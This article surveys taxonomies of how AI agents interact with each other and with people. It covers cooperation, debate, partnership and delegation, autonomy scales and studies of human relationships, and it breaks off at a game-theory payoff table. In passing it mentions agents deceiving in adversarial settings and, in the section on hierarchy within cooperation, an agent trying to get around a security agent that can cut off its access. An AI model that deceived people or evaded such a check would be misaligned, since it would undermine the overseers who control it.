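# Taxonomies of how AI agents interact with each other and with people: cooperation, debate, partnership and delegation

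## The scheme of four interaction modes

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools or messages. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on text that takes instructions and writes replies in ordinary language. Software around the model lets it open files, search the web, run code or message other agents. Agents seldom work alone. A programmer may give one a bug to fix, a company may have several pass drafts among themselves, and a research group may set two against each other to test their answers. Several groups of researchers have proposed taxonomies of these interactions. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues published one with four modes as part of a long survey of how agents reason: cooperative interaction, adversarial interaction, symbiotic partnership and hierarchical partnership.

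### Agents, modes and taxonomies

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines an AI agent by what it does: it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and then acts. This definition easily covers a program that receives a contract, looks up the statutes it cites, finds an annex missing and writes to the other side to ask for it, but barely covers a chatbot that answers a single question. Philosophers often reserve the word "agent" for beings with beliefs, desires and intentions, and they disagree about whether software can have any of these. The paper deliberately leaves that disagreement aside, as many AI researchers since Alan Turing have done.

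An interaction mode is a recurring pattern in how two or more parties relate while they work on something or contest it. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares AI agents with self-driving cars, uses a similar idea. Its archetypes are patterns of interaction between humans and autonomous systems that differ in how the parties influence each other, how far their goals align and who has control. The paper also cautions that the same interaction can fall under several modes, depending on which actor one considers and what each actor wants. This caution applies to every scheme of this kind. A mode therefore describes a relation during some stretch of work, and the same agent may take an order from a lawyer and an hour later debate a copy of itself.

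A taxonomy sorts cases into classes by a stated rule, ideally so that each case fits exactly one class. The rule can use categories or dimensions, and much of the trouble with taxonomies of interaction comes from confusing the two. A case either belongs to a category or doesn't; for example, the other party in a conversation is either human or not. A dimension varies by degree, such as how much freedom an agent has over how to carry out a task. Choosing a cut-off turns a dimension into categories, but the choice must be justified.

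*Relational Archetypes* sets out four modes of engagement with generative AI. In the passive mode, a person receives an AI's output without dealing with it directly. In the deterministic mode, the system's own rules fix the outcome, and the user does not shape it. In the assistive mode, the AI supports the user without contributing substantially to the final product, and in the cooperative mode, both work on the product together. The difference between the last two modes is a matter of degree, and two readers could easily disagree about how much the AI must contribute for its contribution to be "substantial".

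*Extended Creativity* (2025), a framework for creative work with AI, tries to separate categories from scales. It has three structural configurations: support, in which the AI is a tool; synergy, in which it is a partner in a back-and-forth; and symbiosis, in which human and AI merge into a single creative unit. It also has an axis from cooperation to competition, which it calls orthogonal to the three configurations, meaning that a relation's place on one does not determine its place on the other. However, the framework's summary table lists only cooperation under support and allows rivalry only under synergy and symbiosis, so the two are not fully independent.

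### Two questions, four cells

Liu and colleagues classify interactions by whether the parties are two agents or a human and an agent, and by whether they are equals. These two distinctions give four modes.

| | Agent and agent | Human and agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | Cooperative interaction: the agents coordinate as equals and share the reasoning between them | Symbiotic partnership: human and agent exchange insights and feedback and reach decisions jointly |
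| **Unequal** | Adversarial interaction: the agents debate, and their conflicts and uncertainties come into the open on the way to an acceptable solution | Hierarchical partnership: the human delegates a task, and the agent reasons within limited autonomy |

One example can illustrate all four modes. A company has received a forty-page supply contract and wants to know whether it is safe to sign.

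Suppose two agents split the contract's clauses, the first taking 1 to 20 and the second taking the rest. Clause 7 caps what the company would owe if something went wrong, and clause 31 lifts that cap for leaks of customer data. Since neither agent has read both clauses, neither sees the danger until they combine their findings. For Liu and colleagues, agents in this cell reach a shared goal through explicit communication, planning and joint decisions. Communication has to come first here because dividing the contract saves time but separates clauses that need to be read together.

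The two agents can also argue, one for signing and one against. The agent against signing first cites clause 31. Its opponent replies that the company will hold no customer data under this contract, and the first agent looks for a clause that contradicts this. Liu and colleagues call this reasoning strategic, since each agent has to respond to its opponent's moves, and they also include negotiation, deception and contests of skill in this cell. Their diagram's caption mentions debates driven by performance or by security concerns.

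The first mode in the human column is partnership, as when a lawyer and an agent revise their reading of a contract together. The lawyer thinks the renewal clause is harmless, but the agent points out that the cancellation deadline falls a week before the supplier has to announce next year's price. The lawyer knows that this supplier has always accepted late cancellations, and the agent asks whether that is in writing anywhere. They end with a reading that neither had at the start. An agent in such a partnership has to reason about what the human wants, adapt as the work goes on, explain itself and anticipate needs. Liu and colleagues write that the agent and its human partner "co-evolve".

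In the last case, the lawyer orders the agent to list the termination clauses. The agent still has to make some decisions, such as whether a clause headed "Suspension" counts as termination if it allows the supplier to stop deliveries for good. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement a hierarchical partnership in their diagram and "hierarchical directive" interaction in their text, where they stress that such systems should be controllable and transparent. The human supervises or instructs the agent through commands or feedback on its output.

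Whether the other party is human is a yes-or-no question, but equality looks much more like a scale. An agent that may only list clauses stands far below the lawyer. One that may also decide which clauses deserve a warning stands somewhat higher, and one whose objections the lawyer has promised to answer in writing stands higher still. Liu and colleagues write that symbiotic systems aim at "more egalitarian" collaboration, which fits a scale. Yet their grid has two rows, with no rule for where the upper one begins, and "equal" could refer to power, ability or a share in the decision.

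The four cells also do not cover every kind of interaction. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) recognises "rivalrous" dealings between agents and people, which do not fit anywhere in the human column. A third yes-or-no question, such as whether the parties want the same outcome, would double the number of cells to eight, and at least one of the new cells would cover these dealings.

### One kind of reasoning among four

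The grid is part of a larger scheme in which Liu and colleagues classify the reasoning of AI agents into four kinds, along lines that neuroscience suggests for the human brain. Perceptual reasoning interprets what comes in through sight, sound, touch or language. Dimensional reasoning deals with space and time. Logical reasoning covers induction (from cases to a rule), deduction (from premises to what follows from them) and abduction (from an observation to its most likely explanation). Interactive reasoning takes place between an agent and other agents, people or its environment, and the four interaction modes are its subtypes. Liu and colleagues treat spotting relations and analogies as part of perceptual reasoning in the text, but as a fifth kind of reasoning in one overview diagram.

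Reviewing the contract takes all of these kinds of reasoning. The agent reasons perceptually when it reads a scanned page with a handwritten amendment. It uses dimensional reasoning to work out that ninety days' notice before the end of the year means early October, and deduction to conclude from clauses 7 and 31 that a data leak would expose the company to unlimited costs. It reasons interactively when it asks itself why the lawyer wanted only the termination clauses. The company may already plan to leave, in which case the penalties for leaving early also matter. Liu and colleagues see the future of interactive reasoning in this last kind of inference, with agents that work out what others intend and believe, and why they act as they do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

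Given that ambition, Liu and colleagues require surprisingly little of the agent in the hierarchical cell. For the other three cells they name an activity between the parties (sharing tasks, debating, exchanging insights). For the subordinate agent they name spatial, causal and temporal reasoning under directives. The survey classes spatial and temporal reasoning as dimensional, and causal reasoning mainly as logical. Once it had its order, an agent could do all three without interacting with anyone. But the question of why the lawyer asked only for termination clauses arises in this cell if it arises anywhere, because a subordinate that misreads the purpose of an order can carry it out exactly and still fail.

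Interactive reasoning also has the least evidence behind it in the survey. Liu and colleagues list dozens of test sets under perceptual, dimensional and logical reasoning, but none under interactive reasoning. They count CoDraw, in which one agent guides another through redrawing a scene by conversation, as a test of spatial reasoning, though it might have qualified as interactive.

### Where the equality axis comes from

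The division into equal and unequal interaction is older than the grid. In 2023, Xi and colleagues sorted the practical uses of agents into those with a single agent, several agents, or an agent and a human. They divided human-agent interaction into two paradigms, one unequal and one equal. In the unequal instructor-executor paradigm, the human gives instructions and the agent carries them out as an assistant. In the equal partnership paradigm, the agent reaches "the level of humans" and takes part on an equal footing.

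In the basic form of the instructor-executor paradigm, a person gives clear and specific instructions throughout. The agent acts on each instruction, the person responds, and the result improves over successive turns. This takes a lot of the person's time and sometimes requires expert knowledge. A lawyer who has to dictate every step of a contract review, for example, saves little effort by using an agent. Xi and colleagues therefore included a looser form, in which the agent works on its own and the human gives feedback at certain points. The feedback can be a score, in the form of a yes or no, a rating, or a choice between alternatives. It can also be a comment in words, which conveys more of what the person means but is harder for the agent to use.

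Equal partnership also had two forms. The empathetic communicator detects emotion in what people say and replies in a matching emotional tone. The human-level participant plans and negotiates alongside people, which requires it to understand others' beliefs, goals and intentions, draw up joint plans and make proposals that others will accept. The two forms have little in common, so in 2023 "equal" already covered both agents with a human-like manner, such as a chatbot that consoles a customer but has no share in any decision, and agents with a real part in deciding, such as one that plans a joint move in a game.

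For interactions between agents, Xi and colleagues used different labels, cooperative interaction "for complementarity" and adversarial interaction "for advancement", and attached no rank to either. Agents cooperate because each can do something the others cannot, and they oppose each other because criticism can correct a mistaken belief that an agent would otherwise keep.

The grid of 2025 has these four classes in it, two for agents and two for people. The resemblance extends to the examples. Liu and colleagues discuss eight systems in their text on interaction, and Xi and colleagues had placed all eight under the corresponding headings two years before:

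- cooperative: DERA, in which two agents improve a text through dialogue, and RoCo, in which robots talk a task over before they act;
- adversarial: MAD, a debate procedure, and ChatEval, a panel of agents that debates the quality of a text;
- instructor-executor, later hierarchical: LISSA, a conversation coach for teenagers with autism, and PEER, a writing assistant;
- equal partnership, later symbiotic: SAPIEN, a set of virtual characters that display emotions, and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy and sits oddly among partners, since the people it negotiates with are also its rivals.

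The match is so complete that the later scheme probably grew out of the earlier one. Liu and colleagues added the claim that the same axis applies to both columns. They took the question that had divided human-agent interaction, whether the parties are equal, and applied it to pairs of agents, putting cooperation in the equal row and adversarial interaction in the unequal one. They do this only in the diagram, however. In their text, they still describe interaction between agents only as cooperative or adversarial, as in 2023, and bring in egalitarian relations when they discuss people.

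If the axis does run through both columns, findings about one column could apply to the other, which a list of four unconnected types would give no reason to expect. What researchers learn about how a lawyer should word an order to an agent might also hold for an agent giving orders to other agents. The ways two equal agents go wrong together might help predict how a lawyer and an agent will.

### What such a scheme is for

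A taxonomy's most practical use is in comparing designs before building one. Each way of reviewing the contract has drawbacks. Xi and colleagues recommended adversarial arrangements for work that demands high-quality answers and accurate decisions, but warned that they need much more computation and that the agents may settle on a wrong answer with full confidence. Close instruction takes up a lawyer's time. For a routine confidentiality agreement, an order and a quick check may be enough, while a contract on which the company's survival depends could justify the debate, the joint reading with the lawyer, or one after the other.

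It also helps to compare studies, provided that terms mean the same thing in each, which they often do not. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) sorts data exploration systems in which both the user and the software can take the lead. It codes how the agents in each system interact as independent, cooperative or competitive. Independent agents each complete their own task towards an overall goal, while cooperative agents solve tasks together. Two agents that split a contract and never consult each other are independent under these codes, but Liu and colleagues would probably call them cooperative, because they count equals who share out the reasoning as cooperating. Pooling results on "cooperative agents" from both sources would therefore combine systems in which agents communicate and systems in which they do not.

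The word "symbiotic" is worse, because it is also used for a different kind of interaction. Its use in this field goes back to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined humans and computers working closely together to solve problems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the same vision but defines the term differently from the grid. It distinguishes autonomous agents, such as one that learns a game by playing itself, from delegated agents, such as one that completes a programming task for a developer. Symbiotic agency is a special case of delegation in which the mandate continues over time instead of ending with the task. The agent keeps track of the person's situation and adapts its help within authorised limits. The paper's example is an always-present personal assistant. On the grid of Liu and colleagues, such an assistant belongs in the hierarchical cell, directly below the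 one labelled "symbiotic", because it acts under a person's mandate.

The third use is assigning responsibility, and this is where the row matters most. Suppose the company signs and an unnoticed termination clause costs it a year's revenue. If the lawyer ordered a list and the agent left the clause out, one asks whether the order was clear, whether the agent was fit for the task and whether the lawyer should have checked. If they worked out the reading together, it is much harder to separate the lawyer's error from the agent's, although only the lawyer can answer for it to the client. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* includes a mandate and its governance in the definition of a delegated agent, and an inquiry can use these to establish what the agent was allowed to do and who allowed it. A partnership of equals has no such document unless somebody writes one.

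### Two puzzles

The grid puts contest in the unequal row, which is hard to explain. Two agents that argue for and against the contract may run on the same model, read the same forty pages and get the same number of turns. They seem no less equal than the two agents that split the clauses. Liu and colleagues refer to "unequal conditions" but do not explain what is unequal.

Other classifications separate the two cases by the agents' objectives. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, defines interaction as cooperative when the agents share an objective and competitive when their individual objectives conflict, partly or fully, regardless of rank. But this distinction does not cleanly separate the two agents that argue over the contract from the two that split the work, either. Both pairs serve a company that wants to know whether to sign, and Xi and colleagues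 held that agents strive towards a shared objective however they interact. The arguing agents have opposite assignments but a common purpose, and the grid does not record purpose.

The scheme also has no place for agents that manage other agents. Suppose the lawyer gives the whole contract to one agent, which divides it among three others, reviews their work and rejects the part that is too vague. The lawyer's relation to the first agent is hierarchical. The first agent's relation to the other three is just as unequal, but the hierarchical cell requires a human on one side. Of the two cells for agents, the upper is for equals and the lower is for opponents, and a manager agent and its workers are neither.

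Xi and colleagues counted such cases as cooperation. They included the idea of a coordinating agent that gathers all the other agents' responses and updates the final answer. They also included CAMEL, a system in which one agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who carries them out. If a person gave the same instructions in place of the first agent, the relation would fall under their instructor-executor paradigm, and they would call it unequal.

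## What makes an interaction equal or unequal

*Nature's Insight* (2025), a survey by Liu and colleagues, bases its grid on equality but doesn't define the term. It comes closest in two passing phrases: "control hierarchies", in the diagram's caption, and a shift "from one-way control to two-way reasoning", in the text on human-agent interaction. The first phrase suggests that two parties are equal if neither controls the other, and the second that they are equal if each responds to the other's reasoning. These tests can give different results. For example, an employee and a boss who respond to each other's arguments are equal by the second test, but not by the first if the boss can still make the final decision.

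### Six kinds of equality

Two parties can be equal or unequal in at least six respects: authority, final responsibility, initiative, information, ability and stake.

Authority is the standing to give instructions or reject work in a way that binds the other party. The lawyer has it over the agent that lists termination clauses. Authority is narrower than power. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) note in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that unequal power need not mean unequal authority. The only supplier of a part has great power over a company that needs it, but no standing to give the company orders.

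Final responsibility lies with whoever has to answer for the outcome to someone outside the pair, such as a client or a court. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) cites Flemisch and colleagues for the view that an agent should have authority if people will hold it responsible. Authority and responsibility do not always go together, and neither has to go with control. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 3 car has control for most of the trip, including overtaking and choosing the route, but the driver still has a duty to step in and must be able to do so within about ten seconds if the lane markings disappear or the weather turns bad. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Beller, Flemisch and colleagues) treats ability, authority, control and responsibility as four separate concepts.

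A party has the initiative when it decides what happens next without waiting for the other to ask. Initiative is easy to confuse with permission, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the two by grading an agent's independence separately from the actions it may take part in. At the first of its five levels, the agent only observes. At the second it may analyse and propose, at the third it acts once a human has approved, at the fourth it acts alone within set limits, and at the fifth it may also pass limited authority to subordinates. An agent might therefore have permission to write to the supplier but still need the lawyer's approval for each letter.

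Information is what each party knows that is relevant to the task, and ability is how well each would do the task given the same information. A trainee who has read the whole file may know more about a case than the senior partner and still judge it worse. Ability is distinct from initiative. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

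A party's stake is what it could gain or lose. The lawyer could lose a client over the contract, while the agent has no job, money or reputation at risk, at least in any ordinary sense.

The four ways of reviewing the contract look quite different when scored on all six. The table assumes that the agents in each pair run on the same model and that nobody has put one of them in charge. "Mixed" means that each party is ahead in some part.

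| | Two agents split the clauses | Two agents argue | Lawyer and agent read together | Lawyer gives an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Equal: neither can bind the other | Equal: neither can bind the other | Unequal: the lawyer can overrule the agent | Unequal: the lawyer instructs the agent |
| Final responsibility | Equal: neither has any | Equal: neither has any | Unequal: the lawyer answers to the client | Unequal: the lawyer answers to the client |
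| Initiative | Equal: each plans its own half | Nearly equal: the opening speaker picks the first clause | Equal: both raise points unasked | Unequal: the lawyer sets the task |
| Information | Mixed: each has read what the other has not | Equal: both have read all forty pages | Mixed: the lawyer knows the supplier, the agent the details of the text | Mixed: the lawyer knows the purpose, the agent the details of the text |
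| Ability | Equal | Equal | Mixed: the agent searches faster, the lawyer judges the commercial risk better | Mixed, for the same reasons |
| Stake | Equal: neither has any | Equal: neither has any | Unequal: the lawyer's reputation | Unequal: the lawyer's reputation |

The arguing agents are about as equal as any pair could be, yet Liu and colleagues place them in the unequal row. The agents that split the clauses are less equal, since each knows only half the contract until they compare notes. The lawyer and the agent who read together are supposed to be equals, but they are clearly equal only in initiative, which is also the only respect in which the joint reading differs from the order. Initiative therefore mostly explains the division between the rows in the human column, but none of the six respects explains it in the agent column.

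The grid is hard to defend by saying that a debate is unequal because it ends with a winner. Liu and colleagues write of debates "in unequal conditions", which suggests that the inequality is present from the start. If having a winner made an interaction unequal, a joint reading would also be unequal whenever the lawyer's view prevailed.

The scores depend on the set-up, and a designer can change one without changing the others. Giving one of the arguing agents a stronger model makes the pair unequal in ability. Making one agent the other's manager changes authority but not ability or stake, so an experimenter can test the effect of a manager's authority alone.

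### Two classes or a scale

Engineers were grading such relations long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. Millot and Lemoine (1998), as described by Rauffet, instead divided cooperation between people and machines into two classes, vertical and horizontal. In vertical cooperation, one party supervises the process, has authority and is responsible for the decisions, although it may ask the other for advice. In horizontal cooperation, neither party has authority over the other, and they share out tasks at the same level and have to manage any interference between them.

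Like the split Liu and colleagues use, this one has two classes, but it comes with a criterion that sorts the contract cases differently. Both pairs of agents cooperate horizontally, including the pair that argues. Both of the lawyer's arrangements are vertical, because the lawyer can overrule the agent even while they read together. The two classes therefore match the grid's columns, and the distinction between its rows is lost. A manager agent and its workers, who have no cell in the grid, are a vertical case.

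Rauffet also describes Schmidt's typology, which classifies cooperation by what the parties do for each other and applies to any structure. In augmentative cooperation, parties with the same know-how divide work that is too much for one of them, like the agents that split the contract. In integrative cooperation, they combine different know-how, like the lawyer and the agent reading together. In debative cooperation, parties with the same know-how do the same task and compare their views, which helps them catch errors. Because Schmidt defined debate as cooperation between parties with equal know-how, anyone who follows that tradition would expect debating agents in the equal row.

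Authority can be hard to observe when nobody exercises it. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test based on who makes the final decision. In sequential cooperation, one party assists and the other decides. In triage-based cooperation, human and model divide the cases, and each decides its own share. In joint cooperation, the outcome combines the decisions of both. The paper classes the first type as hierarchical and the other two as equal partnerships. Either party can hold the higher position in the hierarchical type, which includes models that make the final decision with the help of human feedback. The paper uses "executor" for the party that makes the final decision, whereas the executor in the scheme of Xi and colleagues carries out someone else's instructions.

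By this test, the lawyer and the agent who read together are not equals if the lawyer makes the final decision. Huang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the model prompts the person for feedback and improves with it, and the person then uses the improved model. They still class the model as an assistant because the person keeps the final authority. Triage, however, counts as equal even if the two parties never communicate. If the lawyer took the unusual clauses and the agent took the routine ones, they would be equals, like two judges with separate caseloads. This is quite different from the joint decisions that Liu and colleagues have in mind.

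Knowing who decides helps with assigning blame, and Huang and colleagues warn that accountability becomes more complex when both parties share the decision. But asking who decides only covers the last step. If the agent has chosen which twelve clauses the lawyer sees, it has considerably shaped the decision, even though the lawyer makes it.

A scale can record such intermediate cases. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

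- H1: the agent handles the task alone;
- H2: it needs a little human input to perform at its best;
- H3: human and agent form an equal partnership and do better than either would alone;
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully;
- H5: it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in total, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. The workers stated the level of human involvement they wanted, and the experts stated the level they considered feasible. H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and for 47.5% the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts also differed among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of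 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so experts would probably choose lower levels for many tasks today.

The popularity of H3 is only limited evidence that workers want equality with AI. The questionnaire asked how much collaboration a task would need, and H3 stood for the answer "moderate", so a worker could choose it while picturing AI as a helpful subordinate. Many seem to have pictured it that way, since 23.0% of workers in the recorded interviews described AI as a supportive assistant for some or all of their work. One wanted an assistant to do research and planned to review every answer.

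The scale grades how much a task depends on human involvement, which can be low when the person's authority is high, and vice versa. The lawyer's order for a list of termination clauses is probably H1 or H2, since the agent needs little or no help, yet the lawyer has all the authority. A person who has to label every scanned page for a system that then decides whether to sign would be at H5 but have no authority. H3 also requires the pair to outperform either party alone, so no level fits a lawyer and an agent who share a task equally but do worse than the agent would have done by itself. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the scale to about 250,000 real conversations, where a rater has to infer the level from what people wrote.

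Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user, such as a lawyer reviewing a contract. As an operator (level 1), the lawyer plans the review and asks the agent for help with particular clauses. As a collaborator (level 2), the lawyer shares the planning with the agent, they can pass tasks to each other, and the lawyer can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. As a consultant (level 3), the lawyer gives feedback while the agent plans and leads. The lawyer can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs consent for an important step. An observer (level 5) can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

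Level 2 comes closest to equality, and Feng and colleagues describe it as a balance between human and AI agency. But the lawyer keeps the right to take over, so the two share initiative but not authority. At higher levels, the agent has more initiative and the lawyer has fewer ways to intervene. Feng and colleagues describe no level at which the agent could give the lawyer a binding order, and at the top of their scale the user is absent from the work rather than subordinate to the agent.

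These levels distinguish between unequal relations that a binary split would put in the same hierarchical cell. The lawyer might order a list of clauses and then direct each step, or give the order and afterwards only be able to read a log. The relation is equally unequal in both cases, but a lawyer who directs each step can correct a missed clause within minutes. If the lawyer can only read a log, the agent may build the rest of its analysis on the omission, and Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound in this way over many steps.

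Their definition of a user also covers more cases than the grid. A user is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so a manager agent can be the user of its workers. It may act as their operator or only approve their results. A worker does not become the manager's user by asking it a question in return.

Different scales are hard to compare. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews several, including that of Morris and colleagues (2023), which puts "co-equal" collaboration at level 3. Feng and colleagues put the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. Both scales include a consultant, but this is the AI in Morris's scale and the user in Feng's. Two companies that both report a "level 3 agent" might therefore mean different things.

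It is also hard to make a scale measure only one thing. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, but the test they propose would largely measure capability. It first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, consultation and closer collaboration until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. A skilled agent could be rated level 5 and a less skilled one level 2, even if their developers had designed them for the same role.

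One remedy is to use several scales. Parasuraman and colleagues refined the old levels of automation into types and levels, and Rauffet lists four functions that designers can allocate to a human or a machine: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An agent might gather all the information itself but make none of the decisions. Separate grades, like the columns of the table above, show this difference, but they don't provide a single measure of whether two parties are equal.

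### Inequality and hostility

None of the six respects concerns whether the parties are for or against each other. Putting opponents in the unequal row would still make sense if inequality and hostility usually occurred together. Psychologists have studied whether people think of the two as occurring together in human relationships.

Wish, Deutsch and Kaplan (1976), in *Perceived dimensions of interpersonal relations*, had 87 people rate 20 of their own relationships and 25 typical ones, such as husband and wife, on many scales running between opposites. They analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, which places similar relationships close together on a map, and interpreted the map using four dimensions. One ran from cooperative and friendly to competitive and hostile, and a separate one from equal to unequal. The other two ran from intense to superficial, and from informal and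 emotional to formal and task-oriented.

This study was small, with 87 participants and 45 relationships. In *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*, Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 721 people and got the same results, then ran a much larger study. They collected 30 features of relationships from 15 existing theories, and used language-processing software and manual checks to compile a list of 159 relationships, from siblings to master and servant. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and excluded 248 who failed attention checks. Each participant rated a handful of the relationships on about ten features by moving a slider between two opposite phrases. The researchers asked participants to use general knowledge about such relationships, including stereotypes, rather than personal experience.

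The team averaged the answers and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping features with a few components. If relationships that score high on intimacy also score high on expressions of love, for example, one component can stand in for both features. Five components accounted for 82.14% of the variation in the ratings. (The individual shares in the paper's figure add up to slightly more.)

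| Component | Share of variation | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 25.4% | Formal: co-workers | Informal: wife and husband |
| Exchange | 17.5% | Concrete goods: dealer and buyer | Intangibles such as love: brother and sister |
| Valence | 16.6% | Harmony: church members | Conflict: bully and victim |
| Activeness | 15.7% | Close: siblings | Distant: strangers |
| Equality | 7.4% | Equal: sports rivals | Unequal: man and God |

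The paper's examples of equals include pen friends and sports rivals. Raters saw sports rivals as having equal power even though they want opposite results. Politicians and their supporters are at the unequal end, although they generally want the same candidate to win. A relationship can also be both hostile and unequal, like that of slave and master, which appears at the conflict end of valence.

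Equality emerged as a component of its own, which suggests that raters distinguished it from valence. Had they thought of unequal relationships as hostile and equal ones as friendly, their ratings of equality would have followed their ratings of conflict, and a single component would have covered both. The lack of correlation between equality and valence is a product of the method, because principal component analysis makes its components uncorrelated, and the rotation that Cheng and colleagues then applied to make them easier to interpret keeps them that way. Other statistical methods, including factor analysis and multidimensional scaling, produced the same five components.

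Cheng and colleagues also asked 60 people in a laboratory to sort the 159 relationships into groups of their own choosing, a method that does not depend on this kind of analysis. Six types emerged: hostile, familial, romantic, affiliative, transactional and power relationships. Participants therefore separated power from hostility without being prompted to. When the team analysed the labels that participants had given their groups, power was a branch of public relationships, alongside transactions, and hostility was a branch of its own.

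Equality's share is less than half that of valence, but the shares depend on which 30 features went into the survey. A list with more features related to rank would have raised the figure for equality, so its smaller share does not establish that Liu and colleagues chose the less important of the two for their axis. Equality's weight also seems to vary with time and place. When the team analysed language models trained on ancient and modern Chinese texts, equality explained a larger proportion of the variance in how the ancient texts represented relationships (0.243) than in how the modern ones did (0.148).

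*Mapping Human Relationships* reports that a journal rejected the first version of the study because all its participants were American. The researchers then added three features and surveyed 17,686 people in 19 regions and ten languages. They found the same five components in the pooled data and in each region. A field study with 229 Mosuo people, a small matrilineal farming society in south-western China, supported the same structure. However, people judged some relationships differently. Chinese participants considered family relationships such as uncle and nephew more unequal than Americans did, while the two groups largely agreed about relationships at work. People who share the concept of equality can therefore still disagree about who is equal, and the same may happen when they classify interactions with AI agents.

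These findings concern everyday beliefs about human relationships, which Cheng and colleagues caution may differ from how relationships in society really work. None of the 159 relationships they studied involved an AI agent, so the findings cannot settle whether two debating agents are equal. They do remove the most natural reason for assuming that opponents are unequal, so anyone who puts contest and inequality in one cell of a taxonomy needs a separate argument for it.

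### Hierarchy within cooperation

Unequal relations can also be cooperative. Earp and colleagues theorize that human relationships serve four cooperative functions, each of which solves a coordination problem: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Care means helping people according to need, without expecting a particular return. Transaction keeps exchanges fair over time. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority over one another for their mutual benefit, which includes leading well and avoiding domination.

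Earp and colleagues argue that relationships based on care and those based on transaction can each be hierarchical or not. Parent and child have a hierarchical relationship based on care, while close friends of similar age care for each other without hierarchy. Boss and employee have a hierarchical relationship based on transaction, but customer and seller trade without either being in charge. They also treat hierarchy as a matter of degree, since authority can be more or less lopsided and can cover more or fewer matters.

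The theory describes what people expect of each other and does not claim that the expectations are right. It has some support from earlier studies with American participants, in which the norms people attached to different relationships predicted their moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. Whether people will apply these norms to AI is an open question. Earp and colleagues point out that every AI system has a provider that shapes the interaction from outside, a difference from human relationships that particularly affects authority. For example, a lawyer who instructs an agent shares control over it with a company that the lawyer and the client may never deal with directly.

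If hierarchy can be cooperative and rivals can be equals, the two distinctions combine in four ways. The pair that splits the clauses is equal and cooperative, and the pair that argues is equal and opposed. A manager agent and its workers are unequal and cooperative. A security agent that can cut off another agent's access, and the agent trying to get around it, would be unequal and opposed. Liu and colleagues provide one cell for equal, cooperative agents and one for unequal, opposed agents, so the pair that argues and the manager with its workers fit neither.

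## Shared, opposed and mixed goals

Many researchers classify interactions by what the parties want, regardless of who has authority over whom. Their definitions come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of options. The payoff is a number, and it is higher for outcomes the player wants more.

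### Three relations between payoffs

In the simplest case, two players' payoffs, u1 and u2, are identical (u1 = u2). Suppose agents A and B have to review a contract, and each picks a half to read without consulting the other. Both score 1 if they pick different halves and 0 if they pick the same half. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B reads the first half | B reads the second half |
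|---|---|---|
| **A reads the first half** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A reads the second half** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent has any reason to mislead the other, but they can still fail because two outcomes are good and nothing favours either one. A single message from A would solve the problem.

In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses (u1 = −u2). Suppose a supplier's agent can put an unfair term in either the main text of the contract or the annex, and the company's agent has time to check only one. The company's payoff is listed first.

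| | Term in the main text | Term in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| **Check the main text** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Check the annex** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A message is useless here because the supplier's agent has no reason to tell the truth. The company's agent does best by tossing a coin, which gives it an average payoff of 0 wherever the term is.

Opponents are in one respect easier to prepare for than partners. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that designers can build a strong agent for a two-player zero-sum game without considering who it will face, because the right strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A game in which both players receive the same payoff offers no such guarantee. If two agents must split a document between them, one that always reads the first half does perfectly with a partner that reads the second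 half but fails with a partner that also reads the first.

Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each convention works well among drivers who share it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

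Most negotiations are mixed-motive, meaning the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the company's agent and the supplier's agent can each reveal or hide how urgently their side needs a deal.

| | Supplier's agent reveals | Supplier's agent hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's agent reveals** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company's agent hides** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

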